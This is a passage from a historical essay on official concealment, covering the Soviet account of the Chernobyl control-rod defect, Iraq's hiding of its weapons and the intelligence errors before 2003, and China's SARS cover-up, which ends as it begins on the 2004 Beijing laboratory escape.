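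The test began at 01:23:04, and the Shteynberg commission found no rise in power over the next 36 seconds. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button; the commission could not establish why. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they needed about three seconds to push out the water at the bottom. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms registered a rapid surge in power. Six seconds after that, a pressure alarm indicated that fuel channels were bursting.

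The commission concluded that pressing the button had set off the accident. INSAG was more careful, calling the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and adding that the truth might never be known for certain. The institute that had designed the reactor calculated in 1990 that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and argued that there was a further trigger. Such calculations are sensitive to the assumed starting conditions. In another team's model, changing them by 20% raised the rate of the power surge from 400 to 1,000 MW per second.

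### What Soviet specialists already knew

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But in a resolution of May 1976, a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the design recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, that RBMKs needed an additional, faster shutdown system. They got one only after Chernobyl. The Shteynberg commission inferred that the experts of 1976 had understood that the design was at fault, but nobody told the people in charge of running the other RBMKs.

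Engineers measured the rod effect directly in November and December 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl, where the new reactor was the one that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram at half power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". The design institute, NIKIET (1984), described the Ignalina measurements in a letter of 2 February. It told the RBMK plants that it intended to let operators completely withdraw no more than 150 of the rods, of which Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 in total.

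The limit never entered the operating rules, and the designers did not change the rods. INSAG thought that most people who knew of the effect had believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

Some managers at Chernobyl may therefore have heard of the problem, from the letter or from their own start-up tests. According to the Shteynberg commission, the operators did not know that the reactivity margin determined whether a scram would work. Their manual presented it as a way of keeping the power evenly spread through the core. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

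Before the Chernobyl accident, much of this was neglect. The commission thought the designers knew of the defects but had never calculated how bad the results could be. The Leningrad explanation looks more like concealment, since it gave plant staff a reason to think a faulty part had caused the accident there.

### From the first suspicions to Vienna

Within a week of the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, had blamed the rods. He wrote on 1 May to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the cause was the design of the core and "not the actions of the operating personnel". On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of the month, eight experts from the Ministry of Power had signed an addendum to the official investigation. The addendum listed the operators' low margin but also called the rod design fundamentally faulty.

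In June, Aleksandrov chaired two discussions of the accident by a council of scientists and officials from several ministries. His institute would have shared the blame for a design fault. The Shteynberg commission found that the council had given little attention to calculations that pointed to the design and had reduced the causes to staff errors.

Yet by mid-June the authorities had announced changes to the surviving RBMKs. They raised the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30 and ordered that nearly all rods stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The second measure is hard to explain unless somebody in authority took the rod effect seriously.

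Valery Legasov, also of the Kurchatov Institute, led the delegation to Vienna. *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, a summary of the Soviet presentation, lists his institute and the reactor's designers among the organisations that supplied the material. The report concluded that the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. It did not mention that inserting the rods could raise the power.

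The report did admit to other weaknesses, including the positive void coefficient, which impressed outsiders. Physics Today's *Soviets assess cause of Chernobyl accident* (1986) called the report "very frank", and INSAG praised a "frank and open presentation". Despite the admissions, an IAEA analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* thought the accident "certainly was human error". Embarrassing admissions deserve weight, but a speaker who admits one flaw may still be hiding another.

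As Nuclear Engineering International later pointed out, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error because they wanted to assure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. INSAG wrote in 1992 that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios".

### What changed between the two reports

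Foreign analysts uncovered the gap using data the delegation had handed over. The figures showed that power had been concentrated near the top and bottom of the core, which implied a weaker steam effect than the analysts had expected. When some of them could not reproduce the surge the Soviet scientists had published, they looked for something else that could have sped up the reaction, and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, although their paper still defended the official account. In 1991 the Shteynberg commission and a second Soviet group described the design faults in detail, and INSAG reconsidered what it had written.

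| Point at issue | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | Safety procedures forbade it | No such rule existed |
| Fall in power to 30 MW | Operator error | Cause unknown, possibly a control-system fault |
| Emergency cooling switched off | A violation | The chief engineer could allow it and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| Eight pumps running | A violation | No rule against eight pumps, though some exceeded their flow limits |
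| Automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines disabled | A violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Low reactivity margin | Operators went ahead despite a clear computer warning | Still a violation, but the operator probably did not know the figure |

The entry on the turbines shows how much the missing fact mattered. In 1986 INSAG reasoned that the automatic shutdown would have stopped the reactor as the test began if the operators had left it connected. But that shutdown used the same rods. Once INSAG knew what the rods could do, it no longer believed that this supposed violation had removed the operators' last chance to prevent the accident.

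The order of events changed too. In the 1986 version, the power began to climb and an operator pressed the button to stop it. INSAG now thought that inserting the rods had most likely turned an unstable state into a destructive one.

INSAG did not retract its first report. In 1986 it had complained of a poor "safety culture", its own term for an organisation's commitment to safety. It now applied that criticism to the designers, the ministries and the regulator as well as the plant. The design had broken Soviet safety rules in force when the authorities approved it. Until 1984 the state committee supervising nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

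Unlike the tainted-meat story, which replaced the true cause with a false one, the Vienna account accurately described the explosion, the steam effect and several mistakes. But it left out the design of the control rods, which shifted blame onto the operators. A foreign expert could have correctly confirmed that the reactivity margin was too low and still have misjudged who was mainly at fault.

### Whether the delegation lied

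There is strong evidence that the Soviet side knowingly left out the rod defect. The report to Vienna listed Abagyan, Asmolov and Gus'kova among its authors, and Abagyan had signed the May addendum that blamed the rods. Later in 1986 the Kurchatov Institute approved a report that compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and found that only the rod effect fitted. It repeated the Vienna sentence about an improbable combination of violations, but added that the violations had exposed deficiencies in the reactor and its control rods.

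The Shteynberg commission belonged to the regulator, which had an interest in blaming the designers. But the second Soviet group of 1991, chaired by Abagyan, included the directors of the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute, and it also conceded that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction when the margin was too low. Because that admission reflected badly on the directors' own institutes, the defect itself is hardly in doubt.

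The clearest false statement was that the operating rules had set a minimum power of 700 MW before the accident. Soviet experts told INSAG this orally in the week after the meeting, and INSAG later found that no such limit had existed. The experts may have lied, but they could also have confused the old rules with the ones written after the accident, which did set a 700 MW minimum.

The phrase "extremely improbable" was also misleading. The Shteynberg commission described how a reactor could reach a similar state without a mistake by the staff. If an RBMK at full power with an acceptable margin of 26 rods automatically cut its output to 200–300 MW, xenon could reduce the margin below 15 within about an hour. Any attempt to shut the reactor down after that might have repeated the accident.

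Ignorance explains some of the rest. The delegation's computer model relied on sparse and inaccurate plant data, and Soviet scientists had only just begun to develop the three-dimensional models the problem required. The 28 delegates' expertise also covered medicine and fallout, so some may have known nothing about control rods. It is less clear what Legasov knew. Most likely, the institutions behind the report suppressed a known defect, while some of the delegates believed what they presented.

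### The case that remains against the operators

INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly. When they could not restore the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping it, which INSAG considered their most reprehensible act. They had also raised too many rods too far for a scram to take effect quickly, even if the rods had been well designed. They had run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling off, which did not contribute to the accident but suggested a casual attitude to safety.

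Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, disputed part of this in Nuclear Engineering International. The computer had shown a margin of only 13.2 rods on the morning of 25 April, but he pointed out that it had not counted 12 partly inserted automatic rods, and argued that the true margin was at least 15. The Shteynberg commission accepted that the calculation was unreliable but still held that the staff had broken the rule. Dyatlov's correction also does not explain the margin of 8 rods just before the explosion.

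The operators' ignorance of the rod defect is a better defence, though only a partial one. They knew they were departing from the test plan and probably realised that the margin was shrinking, though INSAG doubted they knew how low it was. They did not know that the shutdown button could make things worse, and the commission thought they might have behaved differently if they had. Psychologists who studied the plant's staff found them no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants, which suggests that another crew could have made the same mistakes. A Soviet court nevertheless sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison, of which he served three.

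## Iraq, 1991–2003: concealment without the suspected weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under international inspection. The Iraqis hid many of the weapons, secretly destroyed most of them a few months later, and then spent twelve years giving inspectors false or incomplete accounts of what they had done. American and British leaders concluded that Iraq still had an arsenal, and invaded in March 2003. Search teams found no stockpile or active programme, although US forces recovered nearly 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s.

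The leak at Sverdlovsk was real, and so was the defect Soviet experts left out of their Chernobyl report. Iraqi officials in 2003 were also hiding things, but not the arsenal the Americans were looking for.

### Destroying the weapons and the records

Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to disclose all its weapons programmes and stocks. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group questioned the officials who had decided how to respond to the resolution. It published their accounts in *Biological Warfare* (2004), part of its final report. The programme heads had drawn up options ranging from declaring everything to hiding everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, oversaw the programmes and combined several of these options. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles but kept its biological and nuclear programmes secret.

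The officials disagreed about why Iraq had not made a full declaration. One man who had attended a planning meeting said Kamel thought it would be embarrassing and would bring unwanted scrutiny. Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, said Kamel had wanted to keep the weapons for later use, and others mentioned fear of Iran, Israel or the United States. Most of the officials had expected the inspectors to stay only a couple of months. The UN was right at this point to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq had hidden 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents in a disused railway tunnel and a canal embankment, and well over 100 filled bombs at two other sites.

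In late June 1991, nuclear inspectors tried to enter sites at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah. Iraqis fired warning shots over their heads, but the inspectors got photographs of undeclared uranium-enrichment equipment. The leadership panicked, fearing another war. Mahmud Bilal, a scientist who had led the work of putting biological agents into weapons, got a telephone call ordering him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When he said this was impossible, his superior told him to use the air force and the missile force. Over the summer his teams neutralised the biological agents with chemicals and blew up the casings.

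Iraq left few records of the destruction. Rihab Taha, who ran the bacterial weapons programme, said that Kamel had given a spoken order in early May to destroy the biological agents and all the documents about making them. The order made sense because the government denied having had such a programme and a record of destroyed anthrax would have proved otherwise, but Iraq would later need such records to prove that it had disarmed.

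Kamel kept Al Hakam, the main anthrax plant, where staff began making biological pesticide as a cover. The survey group judged that Iraq had meant to resume work on biological weapons when it could and had abandoned the programme only around the end of 1995. The inspectors of the early 1990s were therefore right to distrust what Iraq told them.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 and talked to UN inspectors. *Iraq's Rejection Of UN Inspectors Led To Mistrust Over WMD* (2019), from the history blog Musings on Iraq, summarises the record of the interview. Kamel described programmes larger than the inspectors had known about. He also said he had ordered all the weapons destroyed and had not documented the destruction.

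Baghdad tried to preempt these revelations. It handed over a large collection of documents, blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted to more work on germ weapons and missiles, as well as a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb. In *Misreading Intentions*, its 2006 review of its own failure, the CIA judged that Iraq had really changed course, adopting "a policy of disclosure and improved cooperation" (reprinted in Time). But at the time, the documents mainly showed the inspectors how much Iraq had kept from them for four years, and they wondered what else it was hiding.

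They had good reason to raise their estimate of Iraq's past programmes and its skill at concealment, but less reason to discount Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone. He had broken with the regime and was giving away its other secrets, so he had little to gain by protecting a remaining stockpile. But he had run the concealment himself, and nobody could check his account against records he had told people to destroy.

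A letter that came to light after the invasion is much better evidence. Husam Amin, the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors, wrote it to Saddam's son Qusay shortly after Kamel fled, listing undeclared matters that Kamel might reveal. Amin admitted that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in the autumn of 1990 as it had told the UN. The false date concealed that Iraq still had the weapons when the UN ordered it to declare them. Amin listed several other lies but no hidden weapons. Because he was warning his own side, he had strong reason to mention any stockpile he knew of.

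### Other secrets in the palaces

In the later 1990s the UN inspectors shifted from looking for weapons to investigating Iraq's concealment, and they asked to search presidential palaces and the offices of the intelligence services. Saddam thought the West was using the inspectors to overthrow him. He had some reason to think so, because the CIA backed a coup plot in 1996 that, according to Musings on Iraq, involved the inspectors. A ruler in that position would probably keep foreigners away from his palaces and guards whether or not he was hiding weapons there.

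The intelligence services also had crimes to hide. They ran several laboratories around Baghdad that the UN never learned of. The survey group found that a secret team under the intelligence service had developed poisons for assassinations and killed people in experiments, apparently until the mid-1990s. It found no link between these experiments and military germ weapons.

As the Arms Control Association recounts, the obstruction continued until late 1998, when the inspectors withdrew hours before three days of American and British air strikes. No inspectors searched for hidden weapons for the next four years.

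### The gaps in Iraq's accounts

Inspectors tried to draw up a "material balance" by comparing the amount of each weapon or agent that Iraq had made with the amount it had used or destroyed, and they asked about the difference. The table combines UN and survey group findings to show the state of several of these balances after the survey group finished.

| Item | Iraq's total | Accounted for | Left open |
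|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads for chemical or biological agents | 75 | 73 to 75 | 2 at most |
| Bombs filled with biological agents | 157 | About 132 | At least 25 |
| Mobile tanks and fermentors for biological agents | 47 | 25 | 22 |
| Bulk anthrax | No reliable figure | Traces of dumping, but no reliable quantity | Unknown |

Some of the missing items may never have existed. Bilal told the survey group that the figure of 157 bombs came from the diary of an officer at the range where his men destroyed them, and that the officer had got it wrong. Bilal's own count was 133 or 134. If he was right, the diary overstated the total by about two dozen bombs, which inspectors spent years trying to find.

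Iraq did lie about the anthrax that inspectors could not account for. It said that after filling its weapons, it destroyed all the remaining anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UN inspectors found signs of dumping there, but not enough to support the quantities Iraq claimed. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* concludes that Iraq probably made thousands of litres more than it declared. A former member of the programme said that this undeclared anthrax was made with about 550 kilograms of bacterial nutrient that Iraq had reported as "lost". Another scientist said that Iraq destroyed three tons of anthrax at the bomb range, which the survey group took to be part of the undeclared amount. The 22 missing containers could have held about 21,000 litres, though nobody knows what, if anything, was in them.

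The inspectors were therefore right that Iraq's anthrax figures were false. Secretary of State Colin Powell went further in his speech to the UN in February 2003. Fox News (2015) reports that he warned of "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax still in Iraq and said, "This is evidence, not conjecture." There was good evidence that Iraq had lied about what it made before 1991, but the survey group thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003.

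### The anthrax dumped near a palace

Part of the discrepancy came from a secret that Taha's staff had kept from their own government. In April 1991 they moved some of Al Hakam's anthrax, and some of the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, about 20 miles west of Baghdad. They were supposed to bring it back for disposal but did not. The Washington Times (2005), citing the survey group's findings, reports that they deactivated the anthrax with chemicals later that year and dumped it on the ground near a presidential palace, in an area surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks.

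When Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme in 1995, the people involved decided to say nothing about Radwaniyah. They kept the secret until several months after Saddam's fall. They told the survey group they had kept quiet mainly because they were too frightened to tell the regime they had poured anthrax onto the ground within sight of Saddam's palace. They also thought that changing their story would complicate matters with the UN without affecting the totals.

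The second reason was a poor one. If Taha's staff had dumped some of the anthrax at Radwaniyah, inspectors looking for all of it at Al Hakam would have found too little. Telling them about Radwaniyah would have given them another place to sample, though it would not have explained the undeclared production. The survey group thought the deception had ended any chance that the UN would accept Iraq's account.

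This is an extreme case of over-suppression. By early 2003 Saddam badly needed a believable account of the anthrax, but his scientists withheld part of it because they feared him more than they feared the inspectors. *Apparatus of Lies*, a White House paper making the case against Iraq, quotes a senior Iraqi biological weapons official as saying, "It is not a lie when you are ordered to lie," but nobody seems to have ordered the lie about Radwaniyah.

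The story depends mostly on what former weapons scientists told their interrogators, and it is uncertain how many of their superiors knew. The survey group had evidence that Taha's superior, Ahmad Murtada, had known, though he denied it. The group still could not say how much anthrax Iraq had made or what had happened to all of it, so the Washington Times went too far when it wrote that the mystery of the missing anthrax "appears to have been resolved".

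### The cheater's dilemma

The Iraqi government as a whole found it very hard to admit what it had hidden, for a reason other than fear of Saddam. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains that Iraq wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, but new revelations made that unlikely and continued denial prevented it.

Whenever Iraq admitted something, it showed that its earlier declarations were false and gave the inspectors reason to look for more, but admitting nothing left the gaps in its account unexplained. Iraq could have resolved this by proving that a confession was complete, but it had destroyed the records it needed to do so. It might also have confessed if it had expected a reward. But in 1998 the United States adopted a law supporting Saddam's overthrow, so he could reasonably doubt that honesty would end the sanctions.

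The events of 1995 fit this account well. *Misreading Intentions*, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, found that Iraq's attempts to "close the books" had "reinvigorated the hunt for concealed WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). The added scrutiny then convinced Iraqi leaders that the inspections were political and would never lead to the end of sanctions.

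Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Both problems were still visible in late 2002. Before inspectors returned, the government told officials to hand over any weapons documents they had. Around the same time, according to *Biological Warfare*, employees of Amin's office were reportedly ordered to collect all documents showing a mismatch between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. The documents filled 16 boxes, which the intelligence service was to hide or dispose of.

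Iraq had a motive to hide the boxes even without any weapons, because every mismatch would have led to new questions that nobody could answer. An outsider who learned of the boxes, however, would have thought them damning.

### Whether Saddam was bluffing Iran

A popular alternative explanation is that Saddam deliberately kept other countries unsure whether Iraq had the suspected weapons, to deter Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. As a prisoner in June 2004, he told the FBI agent George Piro that fear of Iran was a main reason for misleading the inspectors. The National Security Archive (2013), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, released the notes of the conversation. It cautions that he knew he was talking to an American interrogator and may have slanted what he said. He might well have preferred to be remembered as a strategist rather than as a ruler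 whose officials were afraid to tell him things.

The Iraq Survey Group also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended, chiefly out of concern about Iran. This does not establish that he was pretending to have them already.

The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that in 1998 Baghdad made decisions about the inspectors assuming that the United States knew Iraq's weapons were gone. If Saddam shared that mistaken belief, such a bluff would have seemed safer, because he could have left Iran in doubt without expecting the Americans to invade over it.

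But Iraq's later conduct does not look much like a bluff. After 1995 it told the UN, mostly truthfully, that it had destroyed its weapons. In 2003 it dug up the remains of its old bombs for inspectors to count and began destroying missiles it did have. A bluff also would not explain why Taha's staff hid the Radwaniyah dump from their own government. Fear of Iran probably made Saddam reluctant to advertise his weakness, but the cheater's dilemma and frightened subordinates explain more of what Iraq did between 1995 and 2003.

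### How the analysts went wrong

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that Baghdad had "begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" and had probably stockpiled a few hundred metric tons (quoted in Brookings, 2016). They also judged that all key parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Both it and the Energy Department correctly doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were suited to enriching uranium.

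The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in March 2005, found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. It concluded that they had told the president what they believed and "were simply wrong." With no American embassy in Baghdad, the agencies had little fresh information. A review group working for the CIA found that the analysis had relied heavily on material from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions.

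Analysts' most important assumption was that Iraq was still hiding weapons. *Misreading Intentions* admits that they spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, because it had deceived them so often. They took what the paper calls "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" as confirmation that Iraq could hide things. When Iraq obstructed inspectors, analysts thought it was hiding weapons. When it produced documents, they thought it must be holding back others, and when no weapons turned up, they thought Iraq had hidden them well.

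This reasoning breaks a rule of probability. An estimate made before an observation must equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that Iraq has weapons, and thinks Iraq is equally likely to obstruct or cooperate. If obstruction would raise the estimate to 90%, cooperation must lower it to 70%. An analyst who would raise it in both cases should have started with a higher number, or is no longer learning from the evidence. Similarly, by the formula for suppressed proof, a failed search for weapons can at best leave the probability that they exist unchanged.

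Iraq's past deception made its denials nearly worthless as evidence, but it did not turn them into evidence of weapons.

The same assumption affected how the Americans read ambiguous evidence. Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to "remove" mentions of "nerve agents", and presented it as proof of concealment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later military study concluded that he had mistaken an attempt to comply for concealment. Powell also relied on a defector who described mobile germ laboratories, although senior CIA officials later said they had objected to using him. The survey group found no such laboratories and concluded that two suspicious trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

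The public had even less evidence for judging what Iraq was hiding. According to the National Security Archive, a Senate committee found that the version of the estimate released before the war left out caveats and dissents. Whether the analysts' mistake caused the war is a separate question. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and terrorist links, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance.

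### What the evidence supported before the invasion

In the autumn of 2002, it was reasonable to think that Iraq might have some banned weapons. It had used chemical weapons, lied about its biological weapons until 1995, left gaps in its weapons accounts, and gone four years without intrusive inspections. The evidence was much weaker for the U.S. intelligence estimate's claims that Iraq was making new chemical agents and had hundreds of tons of them.

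Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC (2003) told the Security Council that by the end of February 2003 its inspectors had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and that the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. The inspectors had begun destroying about 50 litres of mustard agent that Iraq had declared and earlier inspectors had sealed in 1998. At another site they found a litre of a chemical used to make mustard agent.

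These results should have weakened belief in a large weapons programme more than belief in a few leftover bombs. Inspectors could easily miss old bombs buried in the desert, but production plants and hundreds of tons of chemicals would be harder to hide. As an illustration, suppose an observer was 80% sure that the large programme existed and thought inspectors would miss it 30% of the time. Finding nothing should have lowered the observer's confidence to about 55%. If the observer was also 80% sure about the leftover bombs, which inspectors might miss 90% of the time, that confidence should have fallen only to about 78%. Washington was arguing for war on the basis of much more than a few old bombs.

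The inspections also produced evidence in Iraq's favour. Earlier inspectors had dug up the remains of 24 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed. In February and March 2003 the Iraqis excavated the site again while UNMOVIC watched, and found evidence of another 104, which raised the share accounted for from 15% to 82%. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reported that Iraq had also destroyed 16 missiles by early March and had promised to propose a way to verify how much anthrax it had destroyed.

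Blix had reasons for caution. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 had brought no new documentary evidence, and anthrax was still among about 30 unresolved issues. On 7 March, according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*, he described Iraq's recent cooperation as "active" or even "proactive", but said key tasks remained. He also distinguished missing paperwork from missing weapons. In a statement for UNMOVIC that month, he asked Iraq for credible accounts of the missing items, "or the proscribed items, if they exist".

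The inspectors left on 18 March, and the war began the next day. More time would probably have further weakened the case that Iraq had a large programme, but the inspectors might still not have accounted for all the anthrax while Taha's staff were afraid to talk. Even the survey group, with Saddam in prison and his scientists available for questioning, could not reconcile the figures. Iraq would therefore almost certainly have failed to give a complete account whether or not it still had weapons, so its failure was very weak evidence that it had them.

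## SARS in China, 2003–2004: careers and the hiding of a natural outbreak

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002. It spread to nearly 30 countries and killed almost 800 people before it died out the following summer. The virus came from animals, and KFF Health News' *Why We'll Likely Never Know Whether a Covid Lab Leak Happened* traces it to a civet, a small wild mammal, at a live-animal market. Although no laboratory accident caused the outbreak, Chinese officials hid it, first in the province of Guangdong and then in Beijing.

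A year later the virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory, and this time the government told the world within a day of the first positive test. Officials were more open about the laboratory accident than they had been about the natural outbreak, most likely because of what each disclosure would have done to their careers. If they hid things mainly because they were at fault, they should have concealed the accident more.

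### From Guangdong to the capital

When SARS appeared, China's state secrets regulations already made any outbreak of infectious disease a secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it authorised, announced it. A political analysis in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) describes the consequences. On 27 January 2003, a team of experts sent Guangdong's health bureau a "top secret" report on the new disease. For three days, nobody authorised to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year.

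The cover-up was reflexive, since officials classified the disease before anyone knew what it was. Because it was classified, Guangdong's health authorities could not discuss it with other provinces or neighbouring Hong Kong. When Beijing's No. 301 military hospital admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, its doctors had little idea what they were treating.

Research also slowed because only China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) could legally hold samples of the virus. Researchers from other government bodies repeatedly went to Guangdong and returned without any. On 18 February, after examining just two samples, the centre's chief virologist announced that the cause was chlamydia, a type of bacterium.

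Later decisions were more deliberate. Rumours of a "deadly flu" spread by text message, and on 11 February Guangdong's health officials admitted to 305 cases. When newspapers began to question the government's handling of the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau halted the coverage on 23 February. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, was about to meet in Beijing and install a new government. According to the Institute of Medicine analysis, city authorities hid the scale of the outbreak from the public and the Communist Party's central leadership because they feared disturbing the session.

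Some of the delay had causes other than concealment. The January report neither mentioned that the disease was highly contagious nor called for strict precautions. Canada, which had no such secrecy rule, also struggled to control SARS.

### Jiang Yanyong's statement

On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had seen only 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at No. 301 Hospital, telephoned colleagues at other military hospitals and found that they were as angry as he was. He sent a signed statement to two television stations, but neither used it. Time published it on 8 April in *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). No. 309 Hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died.

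Jiang also wrote that in early March, Ministry of Health officials had told hospital leaders that SARS had reached Beijing but forbidden them to publicise it while the legislature met. A second doctor confirmed the instruction. If they were right, the ministry knew a month before Zhang spoke that SARS was in the city and had ordered hospitals to keep quiet about it, so ignorance cannot fully explain his figure.

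Jiang's statement was easy to check because it named hospitals and gave numbers. Susan Jakes, the reporter who met him, recalled in Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong* (2023) that a source at a Beijing military hospital had independently given an account matching his in nearly every detail. She offered to leave out his name, but he refused because he thought people would more readily believe a signed statement.

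The ministry kept publishing low figures. On 9 April, according to a Hoover Institution analysis, a vice-minister gave a total of 22 and added, "Today, the numbers I report are correct."

| Date, 2003 | Official total for Beijing | Other estimates at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 19 | 60 at one hospital (Jiang) |
| 9 April | 22 | At least 120 at three military hospitals (Jiang) |
| 16 April | 37 | 100 to 200 (World Health Organization official) |
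| 20 April | 339, plus 402 suspected | |
| 21 April | 448 | |

### The patients in the ambulances

Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) came to check the rumours and visited several Beijing hospitals on 15 April. In Time's *Beijing Hoodwinks WHO Inspectors* (2003), doctors said that just before the visit, No. 309 Hospital moved 46 SARS patients to a hotel on its grounds and left about 10 in the ward. Doctors also said that the China-Japan Friendship Hospital put 31 patients, all hospital workers, into ambulances and had them driven around the city until the visit ended, while the other 25 stayed in bed.

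On those figures, the inspectors could have seen about 35 of some 112 patients at the two hospitals, so even an accurate count of occupied beds would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. They got some data on the military hospitals, but PBS NewsHour (2003) reported that officials told them not to release the details. Alan Schnur of WHO's Beijing office estimated, partly from what health workers had told him, that the city had 100 to 200 cases. His estimate was too low, but much closer to the true number than the official 37.

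Cases also appear to have gone unreported at more than one level. A doctor at the China-Japan Friendship Hospital said it had 56 confirmed patients and had reported 41 to the authorities, but the ministry's total for all of Beijing was 37. If the doctor was right, the hospital concealed 15 patients and somebody above it left out at least four more.

### The new count and the dismissals

On 17 April the party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate, prompt reports. Three days later the health ministry raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339. The same day, the party removed Zhang and the city's mayor, Meng Xuenong, from their party posts, and both soon lost their government jobs. Another 109 cases followed on 21 April (CIDRAP News, *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases*, 2003).

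Gao Qiang, the vice-minister who announced the new total, denied that there had been a cover-up. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* reports his explanation that doctors had only recently confirmed many suspected cases and that hospitals under different authorities had not shared their statistics. This was partly true. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld its figures from the ministry until mid-April. But the ministry had previously insisted that its totals included the military hospitals, and poor record-keeping doesn't explain why patients were put into ambulances.

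The party mostly accused Meng of incompetence. According to PBS NewsHour's *Beijing Mayor Fired Over Handling of SARS* (2003), senior officials said he had failed to gather information, track new infections and trace people who might have caught the disease. By 8 May the government had fired or penalised more than 120 officials for a "slack" response, and by the end of the month it had disciplined nearly 1,000.

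At first, Jiang fared better than his colleagues might have expected. The army told him to stop talking to foreigners, but Chinese newspapers briefly treated him as a hero. The authorities detained him in 2004, after he wrote to the leadership about the gunshot victims his hospital had treated during the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. They kept him under surveillance, with varying strictness, until he died in 2023. His reporting on SARS does not explain all of this treatment, because the detention followed the Tiananmen letter.

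### The laboratory escape of 2004

The second outbreak began at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China CDC. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, reconstructed how it spread. A postgraduate student at the institute fell ill on 25 March 2004. She infected her mother, who died, and a hospital nurse. The nurse infected three relatives and two patients on her ward. A second researcher at the institute, who had no close contact with the student, fell ill on 17 April.

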